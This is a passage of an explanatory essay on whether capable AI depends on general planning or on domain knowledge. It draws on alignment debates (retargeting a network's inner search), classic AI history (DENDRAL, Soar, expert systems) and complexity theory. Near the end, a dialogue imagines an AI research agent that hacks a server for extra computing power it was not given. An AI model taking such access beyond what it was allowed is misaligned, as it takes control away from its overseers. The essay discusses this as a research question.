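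This doesn't hold for every heuristic. A commenter on another of Wentworth's essays gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with specialised ways of judging who is likely to win. If its developers wanted it to maximise the number of pawns it ever had, the search would still work, but those judgements and its stored table of endgames would be useless. Finding replacements would probably take a separate learning process. Wentworth's claim is more plausible for goals that face the same obstacles, such as two deliveries on one road network, than for goals that only share rules.

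Wentworth concludes that training on a wide variety of problems should favour a small number of general components, including a retargetable search. Vendrov partly conceded the point, calling the existence of general methods for generating heuristics "a strong argument" for expecting something like A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising partial routes first. Vendrov reported becoming substantially more inclined to expect such algorithms in trained networks, despite the computation they require, but still rejected the argument from compactness.

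Part of the disagreement was over the word "search". Vendrov calls a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates before choosing one. Wentworth defines a general-purpose search as anything that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan for it. A network that used a few very general habits to construct a single good plan could meet Wentworth's definition, and so be retargetable, without comparing many possible futures. It would not be very search-like in Vendrov's sense.

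### Retargeting the search

If a network does contain such a search, it might offer a way to align the network. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes that researchers with very good tools for reading a network's internals could do the following:

1. Find the network's internal concept of whatever they want it to aim for, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the internal search process.
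3. Rewire the search so that this concept is its goal.

The proposal assumes that the network has a retargetable search and that its concepts correspond to human ones closely enough for researchers to identify them. If both assumptions hold, researchers could set the network's inner objective directly instead of hoping that training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good target. Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous, and he expects researchers would need to repeat the procedure throughout training.

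The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that future systems would contain such a search. A network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. If it compares ten plans, or a million, then the process that proposed them did most of the selecting, and changing the goal used for the final choice may have little effect. If a delivery system proposes ten routes to London, for example, it can't choose one that ends in Paris. Shah also asked what researchers would change if the system used search as a subroutine and gave it a new goal every few moments.

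Wentworth answered that retargeting should change only the "outermost call", the overall goal, and let the system keep choosing its own subgoals. In the delivery problem, this would mean changing the package's destination but leaving the system to work out that the truck must first go to Paris. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work like this and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would then fail. But Shah expected systems to depend much more on tuning to their training domains, with search in "a more cursory role".

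The same exchange complicates the argument from human versatility. Wentworth thinks that people have a retargetable search but mostly rely on stored responses instead. He also thinks that if an engineer fixed a person's search on a single goal, that person would pursue it much more single-mindedly than a normal human would.

### What full retargetability costs

The blogger beren makes a broader objection in the essay *Orthogonality is expensive*. The orthogonality thesis, well known in discussions of AI risk, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Beren accepts that developers could design a system for any goal, but questions whether they should expect one system that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs.

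In a system with perfectly general planning, the world model, the planner and the goal would be separate parts, and an engineer could replace any one without changing the others. But planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers often use amortised planning, in which a network learns habits during training and acts on them later. Habits learned for one goal may be very bad for another, and the network may never have learned the facts that the other goal requires. Rewarding a delivery network only for speed doesn't train it to learn what fuel costs, so it will lack that information if its owners later ask for the cheapest route.

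In the twelve-state delivery problem, a table of the best actions needs 12 entries for one goal but 144 if any state could be the goal. With twenty packages and ten cities, the table covering every goal would have about 4.5 × 10^43 entries. A planner doesn't need the table, but it has to do more computation each time it runs. It can also use shortcuts that work for many goals, although these may save less computation than more specialised ones.

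The essay presents full retargetability as one end of a range, with people and trained networks at various points short of it. This fits Wentworth's claim, which requires a search to handle a broad range of realistic goals, not every possible one. A reader of the essay suggested that large pretrained models already have a limited version, because they can pursue any goal that a human would plausibly have. The dispute is then about how quickly retargetability becomes harder to achieve as the range of goals widens, which the essay doesn't measure.

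### Pressure from unfamiliar situations

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thane Ruthenis gave a more direct reason to expect generality. Agents often face situations they have never met, so they can't have memorised the right response. If failure is fatal, only those that can work out a response survive. Ruthenis suggested that human intelligence evolved under an extreme version of this pressure, in which whole environments were unfamiliar. Wentworth agreed that this was important and missing from the essay.

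The pressure on neural networks to learn general planning may be weaker. Ruthenis noted that developers already avoid repeating training examples, but a new example isn't necessarily an unfamiliar kind of problem. Training a network on a million different deliveries encourages it to learn about deliveries in general, but does much less to encourage learning anything that would help in a hospital.

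In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis goes further and argues that general intelligence is a yes-or-no property. Ruthenis compares it to Turing-completeness, since a machine either can or can't carry out every possible computation, given enough time and memory. Ruthenis describes general intelligence as a "heuristics generator" that takes an unfamiliar environment and a goal, and quickly finds good guidelines for action without much trial and error. Ruthenis expects capabilities to rise sharply across many domains once training assembles this mechanism.

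Ruthenis didn't think the language models of 2023 had a general planner. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable. Ruthenis's explanation is that the model puts the new name and number into a stored procedure for arithmetic, and that a vast hierarchy of such procedures could account for everything else these models did. On this view, a model can handle much new material without a general planner.

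In *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, cfoster0 rejects the idea of a threshold still to come. Very simple machines can be Turing-complete, and engineers reached that point decades ago, but finding useful programs for those machines is still hard. The same may be true of planning. General problem-solving methods such as GPS and AIXI haven't brought practical gains to match their generality. According to cfoster0, most progress comes from slowly accumulating concepts, models and heuristics for particular domains. Humans may differ from other animals mainly because language lets them pool this knowledge over generations.

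Ruthenis answered with a thought experiment. Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could read the rules, think for an hour and then easily beat an opponent that moved at random. They could work out, for instance, that the centre square is valuable without practising against anyone. Ruthenis takes this as evidence of a general mechanism for deriving heuristics. But the person would still know ideas such as blocking and making two threats at once from years of playing other games. The example shows that people can plan from a description of the rules, but not how much of that ability comes from general machinery rather than knowledge learned elsewhere.

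### Predictions that separate the two sides

One test is to give a network a new goal in a familiar environment. For example, a chess network trained only to win could be given the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible. It should pursue this goal well immediately if it contains a search that can be redirected to new goals, with heuristics that work for many goals, but it would need substantial retraining if it relies on heuristics for winning. The new goal has to be absent from the training data, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on much of the internet.

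Wentworth's account also predicts that the same internal process handles final goals and subgoals, and that replacing the goal in that process would redirect the network's behaviour in many domains. Researchers have begun to look for such processes inside networks. Finding a small search component wouldn't be enough to support Wentworth's account, because Shah's view allows for one too. Replacing the component's goal would also have to make the network produce competent plans for the new goal, rather than just choose differently among plans made for the old one.

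Experimenters could also vary the training. The toy model of Hubinger and colleagues predicts that networks will rely more on search as the number of distinct situations grows. Vendrov expects search mainly where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomised mazes. The two predictions differ when training is very diverse but contains many such regularities.

Wentworth and Ruthenis both think a network could improve suddenly when it acquires general search. If competence is mostly accumulated content, different skills should instead improve at different rates, depending on the training data for each. But gradual progress wouldn't refute Ruthenis, who allows that a general mechanism could start with little computing power while older heuristics still control most behaviour. Its effect would then be tiny at first, and Ruthenis thinks researchers would need very strong tools for reading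 the network's internals to notice it.

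## The case that competence is mostly domain knowledge

The view that cfoster0 put to Ruthenis, that most ability is accumulated knowledge about particular domains, long predates today's neural networks and grew out of disappointment with programs like GPS. People who hold it can accept that general planners exist. They claim that such planners contribute little, and that most of the difference between good and bad performance comes from what a system knows about the task.

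### Why general methods are weak

AI researchers call means-ends analysis and similar techniques "weak methods" because they need very little knowledge about a task and so apply almost anywhere. In 1969 Newell described "an inverse relationship between the generality of a method and its power". Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg took this remark as the theme of their own work in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971). A method can exploit each extra condition in a problem, but it will then fail on problems where that condition doesn't hold.

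Bennett and Dietterich's *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods* explains the trade-off between power and flexibility using the simplest weak method, generate-and-test, in which a generator proposes candidates and a test recognises solutions. To solve *x* + 3 = 8, for example, a program could try whole numbers in turn until one fits. The same generator would work for a quadratic equation, because only the test has to change. Alternatively, the program could use algebra to work out in advance that the generator should propose only 5. Moving knowledge from the test into the generator in this way avoids wasted guesses, but makes the generator useless for the quadratic.

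The twelve-state delivery problem works the same way. It has 12 possible actions (six drives, three loadings and three unloadings), so there are 12^5 = 248,832 sequences of five actions, and only one solves the problem. If the generator proposes only actions whose preconditions hold, 80 sequences are left. If it also follows two rules about deliveries, only the correct plan is left. The first rule is to drive only to collect a package, deliver it or go home at the end, and the second is to unload a package only at its destination. But these rules would stop the truck from going to London empty, even if that were the goal.

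Most of the reduction in this example involved no loss of generality. Cutting the sequences from 248,832 to 80 required only preconditions, which a program can read in any PDDL file. LAMA's relaxed plans also add power without tying the planner to one domain. Newell's inverse relationship is therefore a tendency with exceptions, and it leaves open how far a planner can get before it needs rules written for the domain.

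In the 1970s many researchers concluded that general-purpose planning methods, known as weak methods, couldn't get very far on their own. Earl Sacerdoti, surveying the field in the winter of 1980–81, called them "insufficient in practice for solving problems of any significant complexity" and listed nine ways to strengthen them. One was to let a general planner call on specialist programs. When a robot needs to be in a certain room, for example, the planner can pass that subgoal to a route-finding program with a map of how the rooms connect. Sacerdoti reported that this had dramatically improved one system's performance. The general planner still controlled the overall process, but it needed extra knowledge to recognise when a specialist program could help.

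### The program that identified molecules

Early evidence for the knowledge view came mainly from DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others built at Stanford in the 1960s. The program worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra. A mass spectrometer breaks up a sample with an electron beam and records how many fragments of each weight it finds, and a chemist has to infer which molecule would break up that way.

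DENDRAL began as a general program, at least within chemistry. One part listed the chemically plausible ways to arrange a given set of atoms, and a second part predicted the spectrum that each arrangement would produce. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that the first part proposed too many candidates and the second was too slow to check them. They tried using the second part to reject bad structures before the first had finished building them. This failed because the second part's theory was most informative about the ends of a molecule, while the first part built molecules from the centre outwards.

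They had much more success with sets of rules, each specialised for one family of molecules, for inferring parts of the answer from patterns in the spectrum. For the amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that these rules were up to 30,000 times faster than the most general methods. The average amine problem took half a second.

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, give figures for one typical problem, finding the structure of a molecule with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom:

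| Knowledge added at each step | Structures still to consider |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 |

When only one candidate is left, the search method no longer matters. But the table somewhat overstates what knowledge achieved. The last and largest step added nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a second kind of measurement, so the program gained new data about the molecule as well as new rules, and it needed both to identify the molecule.

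### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum generalized the lesson of DENDRAL into the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a system performs a task at a high level "primarily because of the specific knowledge that it can bring to bear". They count concepts, facts, methods and heuristics about the domain as knowledge.

One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's reasons is that search often uses a lot of computing resources, while storing what it finds uses few. They see an expert's knowledge as largely made up of such stored results, which is an early version of the idea of amortised planning. They claim that only a small portion of this knowledge can apply across domains without losing most of its power.

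A solver also needs knowledge before it can state a problem properly. After that, each additional piece of knowledge helps more than the last, until the system is about as good as a typical practitioner. Any further knowledge mostly covers rare cases. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach the practitioner's level with 50 to 1,000 if-then rules.

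The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s seemed to confirm that competence is mostly domain knowledge. MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, worked backwards exhaustively from possible conclusions to the evidence for them. R1, which DEC used to configure its computers, worked forwards from the facts. Both performed well with simple reasoning methods, so their strength must have come from the rules that encoded their domain knowledge.

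Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed that intelligence requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control method, because strategies for reasoning are themselves knowledge that a standard program can apply. This challenges separability less than it may seem to, because means-ends analysis applies to both chemistry and deliveries even if it counts as knowledge. A standard program that applied it to any domain would be a general-purpose planner, so the disagreement is about how much such a planner adds.

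Expert systems also had an obvious weakness, which Lenat and Feigenbaum called brittleness. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. They thought people avoid such mistakes by falling back on more general knowledge or by drawing analogies with distant subjects. They therefore proposed adding far more knowledge, about a million entries covering what everyone knows about the world. They expected this to take 200 person-years of work over about a decade and to cost $50 million.

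### What the mathematics rules out

Newell observed his trade-off in programs that people had written. Two sets of mathematical results appear to show that a similar trade-off applies to every possible program.

Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, even when no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The proof shows that a planning problem can simulate a computer. Facts such as "position 4 holds a 1" describe the computer's memory, and three small actions reproduce each step of the computation. A plan exists exactly when the computer would accept its input. A planner that was fast on every planning problem of this kind could therefore quickly solve any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, which most researchers believe is impossible.

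Bylander looked for restrictions that would make planning easy and found three. The first gives actions no preconditions. The second allows each action to change only one fact and never lets it require a fact to be false. The third limits each action to one precondition and also limits the number of goals. The three cases seem to need quite different algorithms, and only the one without preconditions looks easy for means-ends analysis. Bylander called the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning" and speculated that its study would turn into the study of many special-purpose problems. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) builds on Bylander's results.

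Bylander proved that planning is PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. The delivery domain fits this restriction, since loading a package has two of each and no other action has more. Yet fetching the packages one at a time solves any delivery problem. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns only the hardest problems that fit the restriction. Specialists do well by working only on the easier ones. Their knowledge would not help with the whole set, because the result applies to every algorithm, whatever its programmers know.

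In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that if a search method does better than others on one class of problems, it does worse on another, so all methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. For example, a driver might be looking for a package at depots in Lyon, Paris and London, where each depot is either stocked or empty and all eight combinations are equally common. Finding nothing in Lyon doesn't change the odds in Paris, so every search order takes the same number of stops on average.

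Wolpert and Macready, in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, take this to highlight the need for problem-specific knowledge. Similar theorems apply to learning. According to *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), every learner fails on some tasks where other learners succeed. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that people often use such a theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists.

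That conclusion follows only if every possible problem is equally common. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) points out that almost all of the datasets in such an average are random noise, which nobody can learn from. Real data is full of regularities that let a computer compress it into a much shorter description, so a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well in many domains. To test this, Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases, even though the data had no spatial structure.

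The theorems imply that an expert system, too, does no better than blind guessing when averaged over every possible problem. They also assume a searcher that learns about a problem only by trying candidates, whereas a planner reads a description of the rules before it starts.

### Planners with hand-written advice

The third International Planning Competition, in 2002, allowed a direct comparison between planners with and without domain-specific advice. Most entrants were fully automatic planners, which received only the domain and the problem. Three others (TLPlan, TALplanner and SHOP2) also used advice that their developers had written for each domain. The advice for TLPlan and TALplanner consisted of logical rules about which partial plans to abandon, like the rule against unloading a package in the wrong city. SHOP2 used recipes for breaking a large task into smaller ones.

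Among the planners with advice, TLPlan solved all 894 problems it attempted, TALplanner solved all 610, and SHOP2 solved 899 out of 904. LPG, the leading automatic planner, solved 372 out of 428. The planners with advice did better even though the organisers had set some especially large problems only for them.

This is strong evidence that a little domain knowledge can improve performance more than years of work on general heuristics. But the scores don't include the time experts spent writing and testing the advice, and they don't show that planning and knowledge are inseparable. TLPlan used the same search program in every domain and took the advice as input rules, so the planner and the advice were separate even though most of the additional performance came from the advice.

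Outside competitions, the case for hand-written knowledge was partly that automatic planners couldn't represent the problem. A US Coast Guard system planned responses to oil spills, starting from a forecast of where the oil would drift. Its plans had to bring together several thousand feet of floating barrier from different warehouses before the oil arrived, and users could choose to sacrifice one stretch of shore to protect another. Some factors, including politics, were too hard to quantify, so people had to guide the planner and judge its results.

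Around 2001, supporters of hand-written planning knowledge said the best automatic planners could solve only toy problems, such as a delivery task with 9 packages, 5 trucks, 2 aeroplanes and 15 locations. Planners that used a lot of hand-written knowledge were already handling thousands of objects. Later automatic planners such as LAMA solved problems much larger than the toy ones, so part of the gap was due to the limits of general heuristics at the time.

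### Chess masters and a fortress

Feigenbaum and colleagues thought people fitted the same pattern. They observed that humans, the best general problem solvers known, are weak outside their specialities. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra as well.

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon, a co-creator of the General Problem Solver, showed a chessboard for five seconds to a master, a strong amateur and a beginner, and asked each to reconstruct it from memory. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were in random places, the master's advantage disappeared and all three remembered only a few. Chase and Simon concluded that the master had learned thousands of familiar groups of pieces over years of play, and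 could remember each group as easily as a single piece, but didn't have a better memory in general.

The experiment had only three participants, and later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. The experiment also measured memory rather than planning. Adriaan de Groot had earlier studied how players choose moves, and found that grandmasters looked about as far ahead as ordinary experts but considered better moves from the start. Later researchers found that stronger players search somewhat deeper. So knowledge explains much of the difference in skill between chess players, but probably not all of it.

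Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) studied whether people apply a solution from one subject to a problem in another. Their participants read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would blow up a large force, so the general sends small groups along many roads at once. The participants then tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about a tenth of people find this solution without help.

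In one version, participants memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a study of memory. When the experimenters hinted that one of the stories might help, 11 of 12 found the solution. Without the hint, only 3 of 15 did, although they had memorised the story a few minutes earlier.

This is evidence against the view that general intelligence moves knowledge freely between domains. Yet nearly everyone could apply the general's strategy to the tumour once they knew to use the story, so their difficulty was in noticing that it was relevant. In 1983 Gick and Holyoak found that people transferred the idea much more often if they had first compared two stories with the same solution. Wider experience may therefore improve transfer by teaching people the pattern that the stories share.

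### Many small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson brought this position into the debate about AI risk. In 2008 he argued on his blog with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected that an AI able to improve its own intelligence might quickly overtake the rest of the world. Hanson thought "intelligence" was mostly a summary of how well a system does on many mental tasks. He later compared it to "betterness". Cars, houses and schools can all get better, but nobody expects an inventor to discover betterness itself and improve them all at once.

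Hanson argues that a capable system needs a great many pieces of content, and that most progress comes from adding and refining them. In his view, big improvements to a system's basic design are rare and contribute a modest share of total progress. He cited Lenat's experience that machines learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. If Hanson is right, no single group is likely to pull far ahead by finding one secret of general planning, because it would still lack most of the content that everyone else had accumulated. Eric Drexler's vision of AI as a collection of specialised services is broadly similar, and Subbarao Kambhampati suspects that language models recall plans more than they make them.

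Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. People can design rockets and run hospitals, but the time since humans and chimpanzees separated was far too short for evolution to add a separate brain module for each modern skill. Human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains and are about three times the size. Hanson, like cfoster0, put more weight on the knowledge people pool over generations. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because humans gained larger brains, language and accumulated culture over the same few million years.

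### Whether learning is the general skill

The main reply to the Knowledge Principle is that experts do depend on knowledge, but they first had to acquire it. Many people who mastered chess or chemistry could have mastered the other instead, so the general ability may lie in acquiring and combining knowledge.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the same principle applied to learning. Lenat had built two programs, AM and Eurisko, to discover new concepts and heuristics on their own. Both eventually stalled, which Lenat attributed to how little knowledge they started with. Lenat and Feigenbaum concluded that people would have to write a large body of common-sense knowledge by hand before machines could learn much from reading. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported that a project to do this had taken 100 person-years of work since 1984 and that its staff had entered about a million facts and rules.

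Language models have since refuted the claim that hand-coding had to come first. They start with random parameters and acquire broad common-sense knowledge through a general training method applied to text. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among vain hopes. But the models' success supports another part of their position, because the models became broadly competent by absorbing an enormous amount of knowledge.

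DENDRAL's history also supports the reply. Its developers got tired of writing specialist rules by hand, so they built a program that derived them from a general theory of how molecules break up in a mass spectrometer. The program produced working rules for several chemical families, including amines and alcohols. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) describes the project as seeking generality by automating knowledge acquisition. The general theory was still about chemistry, but the idea of turning slow calculations into fast rules applies much more widely.

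However, a general learning algorithm doesn't necessarily produce a general planner. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used one algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength in all three. But it trained a separate network for each game, and the heuristics the chess network learned were no use in Go.

It is harder to explain how a system combines pieces of knowledge without assuming some general process at the time of use. Lenat and Feigenbaum describe a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still cut large parts but that small ones might fall through, even if they had never imagined such an accident. A typical expert system for scheduling the factory couldn't adapt, because it had no information about the base. Lenat and Feigenbaum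 blamed the lack of broad knowledge, but they also noted that a million pieces of knowledge can form a trillion pairs, far too many for anyone to work out and store in advance. A system that handles the damaged machine has to combine the relevant pieces when it needs them.

Some researchers believed that a general problem solver could simply be a "big switch" connected to many specialists. Feigenbaum and colleagues had such a switch in DENDRAL, but they thought its most important position might be the default, which called the general methods when no specialist was available. They left open what kind of problem solving it takes to set the switch. Setting it was fairly easy in DENDRAL because there were only a few families of molecules and the program could guess one, test it and try again. A system with millions of pieces of knowledge would have to set the switch in situations that nobody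 had sorted into families.

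## The case that general planning is assembled from learned habits

Some researchers accept that competence depends heavily on domain knowledge, but also think that people and programs can plan in situations they have never met. They explain both with a single process, in which a system acts from habit when its habits are good enough and plans when they are not. The planning itself consists of smaller habits, and the system stores what it works out as a new one. On this view, general planning exists but has no fixed boundary with domain knowledge, because experience keeps turning one into the other.

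### A search method that depends on what the system knows

The oldest working example is Soar, a cognitive architecture that Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the early 1980s. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, encodes and applies an agent's knowledge.

Soar grew out of Laird and Newell's (1983) proposal, in *A Universal Weak Method*, for a single way of organising knowledge that would produce whichever kind of search suited what the system knew about the task. A programmer would normally write a separate procedure for each weak method, such as means-ends analysis.

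In the delivery problem, a system whose rules specify only which actions are possible can only try them until something works, which is blind search. If it also has a rule to prefer actions that increase the number of packages in the right city, it always takes the step that looks best, a method called hill climbing. If it instead has added rules that link each difference from the goal to the actions that reduce it, it performs means-ends analysis. The added rules change the search method without a separate instruction to switch.

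Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) reported in *Soar* that they had reproduced essentially all the familiar weak methods in this way. They ran Soar on puzzles that GPS had solved, such as the Tower of Hanoi, and on about a quarter of the work done by the expert system R1. GPS and R1 had seemed to represent opposite theories of intelligence. In Soar, the main difference between the two kinds of task was how much the system already knew. A system that knows enough to pick the right action at every step follows a routine instead of searching.

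### From an impasse to a stored rule

Soar's knowledge of how to act consists of if-then rules. Laird explains that some rules propose operators (possible actions) and others compare the proposals. A fixed procedure then selects one operator, and further rules carry it out. An impasse arises when the rules propose no operator, don't settle which is best, or can't immediately carry out the one selected.

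In the delivery problem, with the truck in Lyon and the package in Paris, Soar might go through these steps:

1. Its rules propose driving to Paris and driving to London.
2. No rule prefers either drive, so Soar reaches an impasse.
3. Soar creates a substate, a separate workspace whose goal is to resolve the impasse.
4. In the substate, it tries each drive on an internal copy of the problem. Starting with Paris leads to a five-step plan, and starting with London leads to a six-step plan.
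5. It returns a preference for Paris to the original problem, deletes the substate and drives to Paris.
6. It works out which facts about the original situation the preference depended on, and stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions.

The last step is called chunking. Here the new rule might be that when an empty truck is at its home city and a package is waiting elsewhere, driving to the package is better than driving to the package's destination. Soar can replace particular objects with variables, so the rule may also work for other cities. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* explains that such a rule avoids the original impasse in similar situations by producing the result directly. Once Soar has stored a rule for each choice along the route, it can make the delivery without search.

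Soar has no separate planning module. When it gets stuck, it creates a substate, and planning is one of the things that can happen there. The Soar manual gives look-ahead search as one way to compare operators, but a substate can also retrieve knowledge from memory. Trying actions internally matters most when a mistake would be permanent, as the Soar tutorial points out.

This makes Soar more flexible than the 144-entry table of memorised actions, which couldn't adapt to a closed road. If the road from Paris to London closed while the truck was in Paris with the package on board, Soar's rules would stop proposing that drive. If no stored rule settled the choice between the remaining actions, Soar would reach an impasse and search for another route.

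But Soar plans only when it detects that its habits are inadequate. A stored rule that is too broad may apply where it gives the wrong answer, without causing the impasse that would trigger a search. In 1986 Laird and colleagues listed recovery from this kind of error among the abilities Soar lacked. The language model that kept fetching a key after researchers had removed the locked door may have had a similar problem.

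Their list also included learning new tasks automatically, creating new ways to represent a task, and "deliberate planning" of the kind that specialised planning programs did. People still had to formulate each problem for Soar, as they had for GPS. Its success on many tasks therefore shows that one architecture can combine search and habit, but not that it can work in an unfamiliar domain without help.

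### When a habit costs more than it saves

Storing every result sounds like a pure gain, but stored rules can make a system slower. Steven Minton, who studied a problem solver called PRODIGY in the 1980s, estimated the value of a rule like this:

$$\text{utility} = (\text{average saving} \times \text{frequency of use}) - \text{average cost of checking}$$

Suppose a delivery rule applies to one decision in a hundred and saves two seconds of search each time. Its average saving is 0.02 seconds per decision. If checking whether the rule applies takes 0.05 seconds at every decision, the rule slows the system down overall.

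Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom found the same problem in Soar in 1990. Chunking reduced the number of steps Soar took but sometimes greatly increased its total running time. The slowdown came from "expensive chunks", rules whose conditions could match a situation in a huge number of ways. For example, with twenty packages, a rule about three of them could require checking up to 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered combinations. Tambe and colleagues proposed limiting what rules could express, which made them faster to check but less general. In 1995 Robert Doorenbos showed that better matching methods could let Soar systems hold more than 100,000 rules while avoiding most of the slowdown from having so many.

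These results weaken Lenat and Feigenbaum's argument that knowledge wins because storing the results of a search takes few resources. Storage does take few resources, but finding the right result when it is needed may take many more. A system can do better by working out rare problems only when they arise. This doesn't apply directly to neural networks, which don't check a list of rules one by one. They are constrained more by training and by the limited number of parameters that all their habits have to share.

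### Transfer through shared rules

If planning consists of learned pieces, practice in one domain should help in another to the extent that both use the same pieces. The psychologist John Anderson developed this idea through a series of cognitive architectures leading to ACT-R. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how ACT-R holds its current goal, retrieved memories and perceptions in a few buffers. Rules that match the buffers compete, and the winner changes a buffer or starts an action. Soar, another cognitive architecture, lets many rules contribute to each decision. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), it also doesn't limit the number of items in its working memory.

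Singley and Anderson tested this idea in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* (1989). In one set of experiments, people learned to use text editors. Two were line editors, in which the user types commands to change numbered lines, and the third was EMACS, which shows a full screen of text. The two line editors had different commands but involved many of the same decisions. Singley and Anderson wrote out the rules needed for each editor and used the overlap to predict transfer. Skill transferred almost completely between the line editors and only partly to EMACS, which shared fewer rules with them.

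They also had people learn EMACS for a day and then switch to a version with its keys rearranged. These people still did better than they had as beginners, so they had evidently learned something about editing that didn't depend on particular keystrokes, such as finding the next change and choosing how to make it.

This is better evidence for the position than most examples of transfer, because the researchers specified which pieces the tasks shared instead of just calling the tasks similar. It also fits the fortress experiment, where people had memorised the general's strategy but hadn't practised a rule for using it on medical problems.

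However, rules don't explain everything that transfers. On a strict version of the theory, practice at working out what a piece of code does should help very little with writing code, because the two skills use different rules. In a 1995 study of the programming language LISP, Nancy Pennington and colleagues found much more transfer than this, and suggested that people had learned facts about the language that were useful for both skills. The text-editing experiments also cover only a narrow area. They show that some planning habits are more general than particular commands, but not that such habits add up to an ability to plan almost anything.

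### Knowledge and planning as two axes

AI safety researchers now debate a similar idea about neural networks. In the unfinished dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott agree that an AI able to carry out a six-month machine-learning research project would have to set objectives, divide them into smaller ones, and revise its plans. They disagree about how far that ability would extend. In their test case, the AI runs short of computing power and knows how to hack into a server to get more. They debate whether its research skills would lead it to pursue that option without having been trained to.

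Gillen places algorithms on a spectrum from programs that repeat a memorised sequence of actions to programs that choose every action on the spot by working backwards from a target outcome. Systems in between have memorised more abstract patterns, which they can reuse in new situations with a similar structure.

MacDermott objects that a system needn't have a single position on this spectrum. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. He also thinks that how broad a system's knowledge is and how broadly it plans are probably "two different axes". LAMA is an extreme case of broad planning with very little knowledge. MacDermott imagines the reverse, a model with very broad knowledge that learns to plan only within research, and so might understand hacking well without treating it as an option.

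Gillen thinks this is possible for weaker systems but becomes less likely as they get better at research. Researchers constantly find that they lack some knowledge, go and get it, and use it in their plans. An AI that can do research must have learned this pattern from thousands of varied examples. It would be strange if it could search for information in the world but not search its own memory for relevant facts, especially since searching its memory would often have helped during training. The habit of fetching knowledge therefore links the two axes. Gillen allows that the pattern could fail for some odd set of goals or situations, but thinks it must be fairly robust in a system that makes genuinely new discoveries.

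MacDermott doubts that greater capability means more planning on the spot. In the systems he knows, improvement seems to come from turning more kinds of computation into learned habits, and better habits combine into more effective behaviour. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations plays far better than one with a few hand-written rules, even if both use the same kind of search. With practice, Soar similarly replaces its searches with stored rules. Gillen, by contrast, expects training to push networks from memorised answers towards patterns that cover more situations.

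A single network might learn general methods in training and also store more shortcuts that let it use those methods less often. The disagreement is therefore mainly about what happens when the shortcuts fail. Gillen thought the language models of the time mostly lacked "robust planning", meaning planning that still works when an entirely new obstacle appears. He considered it plausible that written-out reasoning, as in OpenAI's early reasoning model o1, could provide it. If so, people should predict the whole system's behaviour by treating it as a planner, even if its parts are a collection of hacks.

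### How far the fetching habit reaches

MacDermott's best objection to a universal fetching habit is the reversal curse, in which a language model can recall a fact in one direction but not the other. A model might name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, yet fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It would then plan a conversation with Cruise about his mother more easily than one with Pfeiffer about her son. A neural network does not store its knowledge as a list of statements that it could learn to go through in full.

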